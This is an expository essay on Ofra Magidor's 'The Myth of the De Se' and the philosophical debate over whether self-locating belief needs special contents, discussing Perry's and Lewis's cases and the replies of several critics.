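# Magidor's "The Myth of the De Se" and what it means for self-locating belief

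## Beliefs about oneself and the theory Magidor defends

A de se belief is a belief about oneself as oneself, the kind people usually express with the word "I". The standard example comes from John Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). An amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library of Stanford University. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, but does not realise that he is the subject of the biography or that he is in the library described. However much he learns, he will not know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place is aisle five, floor six, of Main Library, Stanford."

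Suppose the biography mentions a trip to Paris. Lingens then believes that Rudolf Lingens has been to Paris, and he may also have a belief he would express by saying "I have never been to Paris". Both beliefs are about the same man, but Lingens is badly informed rather than irrational. Only the belief he would express with "I" is de se. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, introduces the notion through contrasts like this one and gives a rule of thumb rather than a definition: if someone could express a belief with "I", "me" or "my", it is probably de se. Many philosophers extend the term to beliefs about the present as now, and speak of self-locating beliefs. A professor can know that a meeting starts at noon and still be sitting in her office at noon because she does not know that it starts now. The puzzle of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes without knowing what day it is, depends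 on a belief of this sort.

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* and Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, both published in 1979, argue that such beliefs expose a fault in the usual theory of belief. Most philosophers came to agree. Ofra Magidor's *The Myth of the De Se* (2015) attacks that consensus.

### The traditional theory of belief

On the traditional theory, belief is a two-place relation between a person and a content. The content is what the person believes, and it makes the belief true or false. In Perry's example, Carter stands in this relation to the content that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, also require that different people can believe the same content, and that whether a content is true does not vary between people or times. It can vary between possible worlds, since Georgia might have chosen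 another capital. So if two people in the same world believe the same content, they are both right or both wrong.

García-Carpintero, in *The philosophical significance of the De Se*, gives two reasons for this requirement, both taken from Ninan. First, people agree when they believe the same content, and it would be strange to call that agreement if the content could be true for one of them and false for the other. Second, contents have to support explanations of what people do. In Ninan's example, Sally goes to the zoo because she wants to see a panda and believes that going to the zoo is the easiest way to see one. If Sam has the same desire and belief, we expect Sam to go too, other things being equal. That inference requires contents that Sally and Sam can share.

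The theory does not specify what contents are. On its best-known version, the possible-worlds account, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Lewis, who held this view until shortly before 1979, uses the example of the belief that cyanoacrylate glue dissolves in acetone. The glue dissolves in some worlds and not in others, and someone with the belief takes the actual world to be one where it does. Learning shrinks the set of worlds that, for all one knows, might be one's own. One content entails another when every world in the first set is also in the second.

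The account had problems even before the Lingens case. It gives the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 and the belief that 123 + 456 = 579 the same content, because both equations hold in every world; Lewis mentions this and puts it aside. A puzzle that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege matters more here. In Torre and Weber's version, a character called Gottlob sees a bright body in the evening, calls it Hesperus and believes that it is a planet. He sees a bright body in the morning, calls it Phosphorus and believes that it is not a planet. Both are Venus. If the two names just stand for Venus, Hesperus is a planet in the same worlds in which Phosphorus is a planet. Gottlob then believes a content and also its negation, although he has made no error of reasoning. When a friend tells him that Hesperus is Phosphorus, he learns something, although the content seems to be only that Venus is Venus.

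In a Frege case, someone rationally believes something of a thing under one way of thinking of it but not under another. Frege made ways of thinking part of the content of a belief. Other philosophers keep the content a singular proposition, which is about Venus itself however anyone thinks of it, and say that people believe such propositions under different ways of thinking, or guises. Those who describe content using possible worlds can also say that Gottlob's beliefs are really about whatever shines in the evening and whatever shines in the morning, which are different bodies in many worlds. Torre and Weber question whether any solution leaves the traditional theory intact. Still, everyone needs some solution to Frege cases, whatever they think about the word "I", and Magidor's argument relies on this.

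### The amendments of Lewis and Perry

Lewis thought the case of Lingens called for something new. Each page Lingens reads rules out some possible worlds, and he could keep reading until hardly any were left. But a world contains many people, and learning which world is his does not tell him which of them he is. As Lewis puts it, the library has plenty of books but no map with a dot marking the reader's position.

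Lewis's remedy was to replace sets of worlds with properties as the contents of belief. On his account, to believe a property is to ascribe it to oneself. This loses nothing from the old account, because every set of worlds has a matching property. For example, the set of worlds where the glue dissolves in acetone matches the property of living in one of those worlds. But some properties match no set of worlds. Being in aisle five, floor six is one of them, because some people in a world are there and others are not. Lingens has this property but fails to ascribe it to himself.

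The same theory can be stated in terms of centred worlds, a vocabulary that Lewis adapted from W. V. Quine and that later writers mostly prefer. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) writes it as a triple ⟨w, t, i⟩, for world, time and individual. Any property F corresponds to the set of triples in which i has F at t in w, and any set of triples corresponds to a property, so either vocabulary can express the same contents. The time is included for cases like Lewis's insomniac, who knows that he lies awake all through the night of 13–14 February 1978 but at 3:49 a.m. wonders what time it is. Because a set of centred worlds can be true for one person and false for another in the same world, Lewis has given up the requirement that the truth of a belief's content stay fixed.

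Lewis's most persuasive use of Lingens comes late in the paper. Two amnesiacs are lost, one at Stanford and one in the Widener library, and Lingens knows that he is one of them. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. In a world where both men go down, things turn out well for Lingens if he is the Stanford amnesiac and badly if he is the other, and he has to weigh both possibilities before he picks a direction. Lewis counts eight such possibilities but only four sorts of worlds. The good and bad outcomes occur in the same world, "about 3000 miles" apart, so a set of worlds can't include the good one and leave out the bad one, but a set of centred worlds can.

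Perry's original version of the story is weaker evidence than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Lingens thinks of himself as the only bearded man in a plaid shirt who is reading a biography of Lingens, he can work out where he is from the ordinary information that this man is in the Stanford library. He stays lost only if, for all he knows, a second man fits the description. Lewis grants that Lingens could solve his problem by combining the books with what he sees, and replies that a belief about what one sees is already a belief about oneself. That reply will satisfy people who accept Lewis's theory, but others may want a harder case. Lewis supplies one with two gods who each know everything about their world except which of the two he is.

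Perry kept the existing account of belief contents but separated what a person believes from the belief state, the condition the person is in when believing it. He classified belief states by the sentences people in them are ready to utter. In his example, a shopper follows a trail of sugar and discovers that it is his own. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, but each believes a different content, about a different person. A belief state therefore works like a function that takes a believer and gives back a content. In the state that goes with "I am Rudolf Lingens", Lingens believes that Lingens is Lingens, while a deluded librarian believes, falsely, that the librarian is Lingens. Lingens, who has amnesia, presumably believed all along that Lingens is Lingens, so on this account he can discover who he is without believing any new content. His belief state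 changes, and with it what he is disposed to do.

Commentators disagree about which part of the traditional theory this gives up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is the simple two-place relation. García-Carpintero says it is sharing, arguing that different individuals cannot share belief states. That is hard to reconcile with Perry's text, where anyone can be in the "I am making a mess" state and anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, though only Perry can have that belief by being in that state. Torre and Weber's reading fits the text better. On their reading, the state and the content together explain behaviour, and other people may be unable to share that pair. Lewis was sure that Perry's scheme worked as well as his own, but doubted that "the extra complexity buys anything".

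### What Magidor denies

Magidor's thesis is that the category of de se attitudes, "if there is one", requires no "special amendment of our general account of propositional attitudes" (p. 272, quoted by García-Carpintero). Propositional attitudes are beliefs, desires and other states that have contents. The thesis is narrower than a full defence of the traditional theory, because it could still be true if Frege's puzzle forced a change in the possible-worlds account. To refute it, a critic would have to show that beliefs about "I" or "now" require a change that other beliefs do not.

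Magidor argues that Perry's story of Lingens, the amnesiac in the Stanford library, does not show that de se beliefs are a special problem. In a passage that Torre and Weber quote from page 255, she imagines that the library also holds a book of all the truths about Hesperus. Lingens could read the whole of it "and still fail to know whether Phosphorus is a planet". Nobody infers from this that beliefs about planets need a new kind of content. Ninan gives a closer parallel. Gustav Lauben knows of someone named Lingens and knows that an amnesiac is wandering around the library, but does not realise that they are the same person. He comes to believe that Lingens has been to Paris and the amnesiac has not. His two beliefs conflict in just the way Lingens's do, and neither is about Lauben himself. The parallel is a good one, and it means that Perry's story cannot by itself establish that de se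 beliefs are a special problem. But a treatment that works for Lauben may not work for Lingens, and Torre and Weber argue that it does not.

Ninan, citing the first page of Magidor's paper, separates the claim that de se beliefs have distinctive features from the claim that they raise a distinctive problem for theories of belief. A distinctive problem would presumably have to arise from a distinctive feature, but de se beliefs could have many distinctive features without raising such a problem. People may know some things about themselves in a way that nobody else can, and beliefs about "I" may have a special influence on action. Beliefs about snakes probably have a special influence on action too, but no one has proposed a special kind of content for them. Magidor rejects the second claim, which is called de se exceptionalism; its denial is de se scepticism. Stokke distinguishes exceptionalism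 from essentialism, the doctrine that no one can act intentionally without de se thoughts.

Her main target is Lewis, whose version of exceptionalism has been the most influential and requires the most revision. On his view all belief is self-locating. Even the belief about the glue is a belief about oneself, that one lives in a certain sort of world, and the probabilities of decision theory also attach to sets of centred worlds. The case for these revisions rests on a handful of examples. Perry is less of an opponent, because his belief states look much like the guises that some traditional theorists already use for Hesperus and Phosphorus. Torre and Weber class him with those theorists. A sceptic could therefore adopt much of his apparatus and deny only that it has anything special to do with "I".

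Magidor was not the first sceptic. Ruth Millikan argued in 1990 that there are no mental indexicals, counterparts in thought of words like "I" and "now". Robert Stalnaker defended the possible-worlds account against Lewis in 1981. Ninan reports, however, that Stalnaker has also seen a special problem for that account in cases where people agree on the facts but know themselves to be differently placed. Michael Devitt, like Magidor, calls the received view a myth. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than any of them and say that the expressions "de se attitude" and "self-locating belief" "denote nothing".

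The force of that more radical doubt depends on how one introduces the category. If a de se belief has to involve a private way of thinking of oneself that no one else could use, one can reasonably ask whether there are any. Ninan replies that if the term just means beliefs like the one Lingens lacks, it involves too little theory for anyone to object to. One can still doubt, more mildly, that de se beliefs have anything distinctive in common. Morgan (2023) explains this doubt with the category of mammals native to Wyoming or France, whose members have a great deal in common, but nothing beyond what mammals in general share. Magidor leaves the matter open with the phrase "if there is one", and her thesis does not depend on the answer.

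## The messy shopper and the bear attack: does action need a special kind of belief?

The best-known evidence that de se beliefs are special comes from what people do. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was his own, so he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack in his cart.

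Perry seems to have stopped because he came to believe something he would report as "I am making a mess". It is hard to say what he came to believe without using "I". He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could also have believed that John Perry was making a mess and gone on looking for John Perry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that everyone else in the shop could have believed these things without rearranging anything in their own carts. Dropping names and descriptions does not help either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees his reflection and takes it for a man in the next aisle. He believes of that man, who is Perry, that he is making a mess, but he keeps pushing his cart.

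According to the argument from this case, Perry's behaviour changed because his beliefs changed. Yet he need not have acquired any new belief whose content is a description of the messy shopper or a singular proposition about Perry. So his new belief must involve more than a relation to an ordinary content. Lewis put the extra element in the content, and Perry put it in the belief state.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell the story in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) with a different culprit. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. Finally the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. As in Perry's case, the behaviour changes even though the shopper already believed the singular proposition, here under the name "Clark Kent". But the shopper's discovery is not about the shopper.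 Ninan shows that the parallel also holds for Neil Feit's more careful version of the argument. Feit says that Perry cannot have learned a description either, because Perry might suspect that the universe contains an exact duplicate of his surroundings, and then he would not believe that any description fitted him alone. The shopper might have the same suspicion, and then would not believe that any description fitted Superman alone.

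Magidor agrees with Cappelen and Dever that the messy shopper is just a Frege case. Whatever explains how someone can believe that Hesperus is a planet and doubt that Phosphorus is will also explain what Perry learned. *The Inessential Indexical*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that Perry's cases establish only that replacing "I" with another term in an explanation of action can make the explanation false. That holds for explanations of action generally. On this reply, the shopper does not prove exceptionalism, even if thinking of oneself as "I" is a distinctive way of thinking.

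### Two hikers and a bear

Perry has another example in which nobody is confused about who anyone is, unlike someone who doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent. A bear attacks one of two hikers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls John and David. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, and both want John to be safe. John curls up in a ball, and David runs for help. The natural explanation is that John believes that he himself is under attack and David does not.

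Magidor replies that people can act differently without believing differently. In passages that García-Carpintero quotes, she points out that to lift a hand one must first shift one's shoulder blade, but one can do this intentionally without any belief about shoulder blades (p. 259). At some point the body moves without further reasoning. She then imagines a man and a woman who share all their beliefs, but the man's arms are paralysed (p. 262). The beliefs that lead her to lift her arm will not lead him to lift his, even if they also share all their "centered-beliefs". So Lewis's contents do not determine action independently of the body either. Similarly, Jack's beliefs can make Jack lift his legs and flee, but Jill's beliefs cannot make her lift Jack's legs, at least not in the same way. On this view, John and David could both think that John should curl up, but only John would do it, because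 only John's nervous system controls John's limbs.

Cappelen and Dever have a related idea, the action inventory. Their example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. They explain this without using "I". François believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking will save François. Other people in the room may have the same beliefs and the same desire. But each agent has an inventory of actions they can perform, and an intention leads to action only when it matches something in that inventory. Only François's inventory includes "François ducks".

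Many critics took this for a theory of how people act. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, say they meant it only as a "proof of concept". They wanted to refute the claim that action always requires a de se attitude, and one possible counterexample is enough for that. They also give stranger counterexamples. A helpful god might move François under the table as soon as François believed that François was in danger. A chief executive too distracted to keep track of where he is might have assistants who monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one.

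These cases may well refute the claim that every conceivable action needs a de se attitude, but they do not explain the hikers' behavior. García-Carpintero defends only the narrower claim that human beings, as they are actually constituted, need such attitudes to act. Ninan sets the question of necessity aside, except where it bears on theories of belief. If ordinary contents cannot explain why John curls up and David does not, those theories have a problem even if gods can act without de se attitudes.

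### Ninan's argument from agreement

Ninan's own argument turns the two jobs of contents, marking agreement and explaining action, into two principles.

- Agreement: two people agree on something in virtue of their beliefs if and only if those beliefs have the same content. The same goes for desires.
- Explanation: if certain beliefs and desires explain why one person does something, then anyone whose beliefs and desires have the same contents will do it too, other things being equal.

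Ninan applies these principles to the hikers. John has a belief he would express by saying "The bear will maul me unless I curl up". David has one he would express to John by saying "The bear will maul you unless you curl up". They agree, so by the first principle their beliefs have the same content. Their desires that the bear not maul John also have the same content. This belief and desire explain why John curls up. By the second principle, David should curl up as well, other things being equal. He does not, and nobody would expect him to. Ninan concludes that at least one of the principles is false, and that no single content can both account for agreement and explain action.

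Ninan argues that John and David need not differ in any belief or desire that the story leaves out. If they did, then by the first principle they would fail to agree on something, and they need not. They can agree about the bear, the danger and the outcome they want. They differ only in which of the two hikers each takes himself to be.

Cappelen and Dever would answer that other things are not equal, because only John can perform the action that John curls up. Ninan grants this, but we also explain actions of a kind that different people can perform, such as curling up. David can curl up, so inability cannot be why he runs for help. Torre (2018), in *In Defense of De Se Content*, argues that being able to perform an action is not enough to explain it either. In the version of his case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, Anais can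 magically make François duck but does not know it. It is hard to believe that she would use this power, however much she wanted him to duck, because she does not believe she can make him do so.

Ninan also argues that people who agree can be disposed to act differently only when at least one of their beliefs is de se. Suppose two people agree that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira, and both want to visit it. Neither belief is de se, and both people will probably look up routes to Elmira.

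This would explain why the rival theories took the forms they did. Anyone who keeps the principle about explanation has to give John's belief and David's different contents. Lewis does this with centred contents, and Frege does it by making the content of an "I" belief private to its owner. Perry instead divided the two roles between the content and the belief state.

A sceptic has at least two replies, and both can draw on Ninan's own text. Ninan lists several ways in which other things can fail to be equal, and one is that an action is not the most natural or efficient way for someone to reach a goal. David's goal is to keep the bear from mauling John, and David's curling up would not help. So the principle about explanation, read with this qualification, never predicted that David would curl up. Curling up is useful for John and useless for David because the bear is attacking John's body,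 not because their beliefs differ. This is close to Magidor's point about Jack's legs.

The reply works less well without the second hiker. Suppose John watches the attack on a screen and does not realise that he is the man being attacked. Curling up would still be efficient, and he is still physically able to do it, but he does not. Efficiency cannot explain this, since what matters is what John takes the situation to be. But John is now mistaken about who someone is, so the sceptic can call this a Frege case. The original bear example avoids mistaken identity by including a second hiker. A sceptic therefore has a different reply to each kind of example.

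The other reply concerns agreement. Suppose one person believes that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira, and another believes that Samuel Clemens's grave is. Clemens was Twain, so in a loose sense they agree about where a certain man is buried. If both want to see Twain's grave, only the person who thinks of him as Twain sets off for Elmira. So people who agree in this sense and want the same thing can act differently, even when their beliefs don't involve "I". Ninan therefore needs a stricter sense of agreement, but one in which John's "I am in danger" still agrees with David's "You are in danger". Ordinary conversation gives him some support, since David would normally count as accepting what John had said. But Ninan also allows that the loose sense may be the only robust one people have. If it is, a theorist who already uses guises to explain beliefs about Hesperus and Phosphorus can treat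 the hikers the same way.

### What dawned on the shopper

García-Carpintero agrees with Ninan that the appeal to an action inventory is suspect, but thinks Ninan has not found the reason. The supermarket case involves only one person, Perry, who was able to look into his cart all along. Cappelen and Dever would have to say that this action entered his inventory only when he realised what was happening. So they must require more for an action to be in the inventory than that the agent is able to perform it, and pointing out that David can curl up does not refute them. They mean that many conditions besides beliefs and desires contribute to an action, and that one of these might differ between the two hikers or between Perry's earlier and later selves. They do not think anyone can say much in general about these conditions.

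García-Carpintero's own argument relies on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares two situations that differ in only one factor. If an effect occurs only where that factor is present, the factor is a cause of the effect, or part of one. This is how people conclude that a ball started to move because another ball hit it. Perry's situation before and after his discovery fits this pattern. Both times, he wants to keep sugar off supermarket floors and has the same ordinary beliefs about the messy shopper, but he deals with the sack only after the discovery.

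Magidor, Cappelen and Dever can object that two situations are never alike in every other respect, and that some bodily difference may be responsible. García-Carpintero's answer is that the difference is not hidden. Perry is conscious of it. It dawns on him that he is the one making the mess, and what dawns on him is a thought about himself. Anyone who imagines being in his position can notice the contrast, much as one can notice the contrast between hearing a language one understands and hearing one that one does not. The argument then has three premises:

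1. Something that matters causally differs between the two situations.
2. There is no difference in mental states whose contents are shareable and have a fixed truth value.
3. The only difference is a de se thought of which the shopper is conscious.

It follows that this thought is the cause, and that a theory with only traditional contents leaves it out.

Cappelen and Dever complain that single cases cannot support a general claim about human action. García-Carpintero replies that one can repeat the comparison for any ordinary action. If François has all the impersonal beliefs but lacks the belief that he is François, he stays where he is. García-Carpintero says that continuing to insist that some unknown bodily factor might be responsible each time is as irrational as the tobacco companies' attitude to the evidence that smoking causes cancer, though he admits in a footnote that this comparison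 is "unfair rhetoric". In the sceptics' favour, contents that people can share allow a simple account of communication, disagreement and logic.

His argument makes a purely bodily explanation of the shopper's behaviour hard to believe, because it would be an odd coincidence if some physiological obstacle to looking into the cart vanished just as Perry realised whose sack it was. But the second premise is questionable. The shopper who discovers that Superman is Clark Kent also acts differently after a conscious realisation, with no relevant bodily change. By the method of difference, a thought explains that change in behaviour too, yet nobody infers that the thought has content that other people cannot share. If we can describe the Superman discovery as a new way of thinking of an old proposition, or as a new proposition about Superman, the sceptic will ask why we cannot describe Perry's discovery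 the same way.

García-Carpintero concedes that the two discoveries have the same structure but maintains that only Perry's gives a reason to abandon shareable contents. On his theory, when Perry judges that he is making a mess, he also takes for granted that he is the subject of that very thought. Other people cannot share this background belief because it involves a feature of Perry's own thought. The theory may be right, but the method of difference does not establish it.

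### A special thought that is not like the word "I"

A sceptic could also give up the purely bodily explanation and accept that a special kind of thought made Perry stop. Clarke (2023), in *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism*, calls this position moderate, in contrast to the radical scepticism of Cappelen and Dever, who deny that action needs any such thought. Clarke bases some of the case for it on Daniel Morgan, who argued that people who think of themselves as "I" respond to a bear in a distinctive way. Their nervous systems are ready for high arousal, and they intend to run away, rather than intending that a certain person be safe. Saying that an action is within someone's reach does not capture this.

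The moderate sceptic denies that the special thought refers in the way the word "I" does. The word refers to whoever utters it, and hearers use that rule, along with what they know about who is speaking, to work out whom it refers to. A thought has no hearers who need to interpret it. Ruth Millikan suggested that each person has something more like a mental proper name for himself or herself. The name is special because of its connection with practical know-how: its owner knows how to directly move the person it names.

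Morgan objects that people express these thoughts with "I", and that the best explanation is that the thoughts follow a rule like the one for the word. He tests for this special link by asking whether a speaker can choose the word without relying on knowledge of an identity. Charles de Gaulle, who according to philosophical lore referred to himself only by name, would be relying on the knowledge that he was de Gaulle. Clarke argues that the test gives the wrong results. De Gaulle needs to know only what people call him, which is not an identity, whereas nobody uses "I" competently without accepting "I am the speaker". That requirement comes from the word's meaning and from people's awareness of their own actions when they speak. The thought has to be about the speaker, but it doesn't matter which rule makes it so.

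Clarke cites Magidor's discussion of action alongside the radical view, but her main thesis requires only the moderate one. If John curls up because he thinks of himself using a special mental name, the content of his belief can still be the ordinary singular proposition about John. This holds only if ways of thinking are not part of content. Anyone who follows Frege and includes them in content has to ask whether David can share a thought that contains John's mental name for himself, and Clarke's defence does not settle that.

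### Acting without "I", and acting without "now"

Magidor uses "de se" for beliefs about the present as well as about oneself (p. 249), and she denies that action requires either. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, argues that Magidor is right about "I" and wrong about "now". In Morgan's example, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation and fishes in her pocket for a banknote (p. 259). She forms no further intention about herself or her hand, and her body selects the means, as it does with the shoulder blade.

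Morgan defends the example by asking why Ofra donates when so many other people do not. The fact that the intention is hers is enough of an answer, because a person's intentions can only result in that person's own actions. Even if someone took control of an unconscious person's body and used it to shoot a president, the killing would be the action of the person in control. So Ofra does not have to pick herself out as the person who is to act.

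She does have to pick a time. Morgan imagines doing a physiotherapy exercise at 12.03 and asks why he does it then. The time at which he has the intention does not explain this, because he could form an intention at nine and carry it out at eleven. An intention to exercise at some time or other does not explain it either, because it gives him no reason to choose 12.03 over any other time. An intention to exercise at 12.03 will not make him act unless he knows that it is 12.03 now, just as the professor in Perry's story stays in his office until he realises that the meeting is starting. Millikan's proposal is also harder to extend to time, since a person can keep one mental name for herself for life, but the present is always a different moment. Morgan attributes the contrast to the fact that an agent exists at many times and has to act at one of them, but is not spread over many agents in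 the same way.

If this is correct, Magidor's example supports only half of what she says about action. A sceptic might answer that the body could select the moment just as it selects the movement of the shoulder blade. Morgan holds that the agent's own attitudes must always explain why an intentional action happens when it does. But he allows that they may not explain why the agent uses one means rather than another, and a sceptic can ask why timing should be different. Even if action does require thoughts about now, their contents could be ordinary propositions about 12.03 that people believe under a special way of thinking.

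## The two gods and the man who thought he was Hume: does not knowing who one is require new contents?

Lewis's case of the two gods is about knowledge rather than action. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know which possible world they inhabit, so they know every proposition that is true there. Yet neither knows which of the two gods he is. Lewis suggests that they may have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so cannot tell where they are viewing it from. A god who found out that he lived on the tallest mountain would know more, but not more propositions, because, as Lewis puts it, "there are no more to know."

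The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each god knows every proposition that is true at their world.
2. Each god lacks some knowledge, because he does not know which god he is.
3. If someone knows every true proposition and still lacks some knowledge, the missing knowledge does not have a proposition as its content.
4. So some knowledge does not have a proposition as its content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Frank Jackson's knowledge argument against materialism, in which someone knows every physical fact and still has something to learn. Both arguments stipulate that someone has all knowledge of a certain kind, and in both the stipulation may conflict with the rest of the story. Premise 3 is hard to deny, and most people will grant that the gods could be ignorant in the way Lewis describes. A sceptic has more reason to doubt premise 1.

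### Do the gods know every proposition?

In his 1981 defence of the possible-worlds account, Robert Stalnaker denies that the gods know which world they are in. Call the god on the tallest mountain Alf and the other one Bert. Another possible world is exactly like theirs except that Alf and Bert have changed places. For all Alf knows, he lives in that world, on the coldest mountain. So he lacks ordinary knowledge of which world is actual, and a set of worlds can be the content of that knowledge.

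A follower of Lewis will answer that Alf could know that Alf is on the tallest mountain and still wonder whether he is Alf. The extra world does not help explain his doubt, because Alf can already rule that world out. Stalnaker's defence therefore works only if nobody can know which of the two worlds is actual without knowing his own place in it. Otherwise Alf believes the right set of worlds when he thinks of himself as "Alf" and doubts the same set when he thinks of himself as "I". The possible-worlds account has the same difficulty with Hesperus and Phosphorus.

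A sceptic can also give up the possible-worlds account. Ninan, citing Magidor, points out that the case may count against sets of worlds without counting against propositions in general. On a neutral description, each god knows every truth that someone could state without words like "I", but not some others. The god on the tallest mountain would express one of these others by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". If that is a further proposition, premise 1 is false. As García-Carpintero notes, sets of worlds were Lewis's explicit target, but Frege's contents also have fixed truth values and can be shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to block this reply by stipulating that the gods know every true proposition of any traditional kind. But a sceptic who thinks that "I am on the tallest mountain" expresses a traditional proposition has no reason to accept that stipulation.

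Cappelen and Dever say that each god is simply in a Frege case. Alf knows the trivial truth that whichever god lives on the tallest mountain lives there, but not that he himself does, just as someone may know that Hesperus is a planet but not that Phosphorus is. Ninan accepts the comparison, though he finds it harder here than for the supermarket case to construct a case with the same structure but no "I". Someone who is ignorant about Phosphorus is usually also ignorant of some ordinary fact, such as that one body is visible both in the evening and in the morning, whereas the gods know all such facts.

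According to Rudnicki, in *Saving the Traditional View of Contents from the Messy Shopper*, Magidor also objects that contents like Lewis's leave ordinary Frege cases unsolved, and she prefers a single theory that handles both Frege cases and de se cases. Lewis could reply that Gottlob thinks of Hesperus as the body he himself sees in the evening, which turns the planet case into a de se case. That reply may work, but it requires a theory of how people think about planets, as well as the observation that neither god knows which one he is.

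### Heimson and his wife

Heimson is a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Perry and Lewis both discuss him, and Lewis draws two arguments from his delusion.

One problem is that Heimson and Hume are different people, and there is no possible world in which they are the same person. The set of worlds in which Heimson is Hume is therefore empty, and the empty set is a poor description of what Heimson believes. Ninan answers by imagining that Heimson has a supportive wife who also believes that Heimson is Hume. The set of worlds for her belief is also empty, even though her belief is not about herself. The problem for the possible-worlds account is therefore a general one about impossible beliefs.

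Lewis's other argument is more ambitious, since it would count against any content with a fixed truth value. Hume believed, correctly, that he was Hume. If Heimson's head matches Hume's in every respect relevant to what he believes, Lewis says, then Heimson believes just what Hume did. They are in the same world, so if the content of their belief is a proposition, it is true for both of them or for neither. But Heimson is wrong. Lewis concludes that the content is the property of being Hume, which both men ascribe to themselves and only Hume has.

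The argument works only if people whose heads are in the same state believe the same thing. Lewis defends this assumption by saying that the main purpose of assigning contents to beliefs is to characterise states of the head by their causes and effects, which contents could not do if they depended on anything outside the head. Magidor rejects the assumption, as do Cappelen and Dever. They can then say that Hume believed of Hume that he was Hume, while Heimson believes of Heimson that he is Hume. These are different propositions, and only Hume's is true.

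Philosophers have reasons to deny the assumption apart from Heimson. The standard case against it is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth. Oscar lives on Earth, where H₂O fills the oceans. Twin Oscar lives on a distant planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the oceans, and people there call it "water". The two men's heads match in every relevant way. Each has a belief he would express by saying "Water contains hydrogen", but Oscar's belief is about H₂O and Twin Oscar's is about XYZ. Many philosophers conclude that what people believe depends partly on their surroundings.

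Twin Earth also causes trouble for anyone who keeps Lewis's assumption that people whose heads are in the same state have beliefs with the same content. On that assumption, Oscar and Twin Oscar believe the same thing when each thinks "Water contains hydrogen." But Oscar is right and Twin Oscar is wrong, because XYZ contains no hydrogen. They live in the same world, so a content with a fixed truth value in that world cannot be true for one and false for the other. This is Lewis's argument again, with a belief about water in place of a belief about oneself.

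Lewis's followers can reply that Oscar's belief was already de se. Perhaps he believes that the colourless liquid that fills the lakes on *my* planet contains hydrogen. Ninan thinks this could rescue the argument, though it would make far more beliefs de se than anyone expected. But he finds it odd that exceptionalism, a widely held view, should depend on a now rather unpopular assumption about the mind, and the reply would give Magidor no reason to change her view.

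### Thoughts that nobody else can have

Torre and Weber accept that de se cases resemble Frege cases but argue that the same treatment will not work for both. Their argument about sharing begins with the shopper who learns that Superman is Clark Kent. On Frege's theory, the shopper has two ways of thinking of one man. Susan, a fellow shopper, could also think of him in both ways, make the same mistake and learn the same thing.

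Suppose Susan and Perry both see Perry in the supermarket and think "That shopper is making a mess". Perry then realises that he is the shopper. If Susan can share his new thought, she should be able to learn something by acquiring it. She cannot learn that she is making a mess, because she isn't. If the same content were true for Perry and false for Susan, contents would no longer have fixed truth values. She might instead learn what she would express to Perry by saying "You are making a mess", but Perry could have thought that before his discovery, while addressing his own reflection. The "I" thought and the "you" thought also lead to different actions, as with the two hikers and the bear. One could still insist that Susan acquires Perry's thought but has no words for it. Torre and Weber see no reason to believe in such a thought, since it would not change what Susan does.

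The sceptic's best answer is to keep ways of thinking out of the content. Perry and Susan then believe the same singular proposition about Perry, even though Susan cannot think of him as "I". Torre and Weber reply that a content is by definition whatever explains how a thinker's beliefs differ and what the thinker does. If explaining that takes both a proposition and a way of thinking, the pair is the content, and Susan can't have Perry's pair. This disagreement is partly about the word "content", but Magidor cannot treat it as merely verbal, because Rudnicki lists such pairs among the alternatives to Lewis that Magidor discusses. If she adopted them as contents, she would have to explain why only Perry can believe some of them.

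A sceptic can point out that people seldom share ordinary ways of thinking exactly. Perry, for example, sees himself in a mirror, while Susan sees him directly. To give them the same perceptual thought, Torre and Weber imagine that Perry's brain receives signals from Susan's optic nerves. But that could happen, whereas nothing could enable Susan to think of Perry as "I". This difference is a problem for Frege, who made ways of thinking part of content. It is less clearly a problem for someone who required only that people be able to share propositions.

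Torre and Weber also look for de se cases that are not Frege cases. They alter Lewis's story so that both gods have worked out who they are. One thinks "I am on the highest mountain", and the other thinks "I am on the coldest mountain". They agree on every objective fact, and neither is ignorant of anything or mistakes one thing for two. Yet they think and speak differently. If this counts as a de se puzzle, some de se puzzles are not Frege cases. If it does not, the traditional theory still has to explain the difference between the gods.

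There are also pure Frege cases, in which the mistake does not involve "I". Someone might introduce one name for whoever proved the completeness of first-order logic and another for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and believe that one was a woman and the other a man, though both names refer to Kurt Gödel. Torre and Weber conclude that neither puzzle is an instance of the other.

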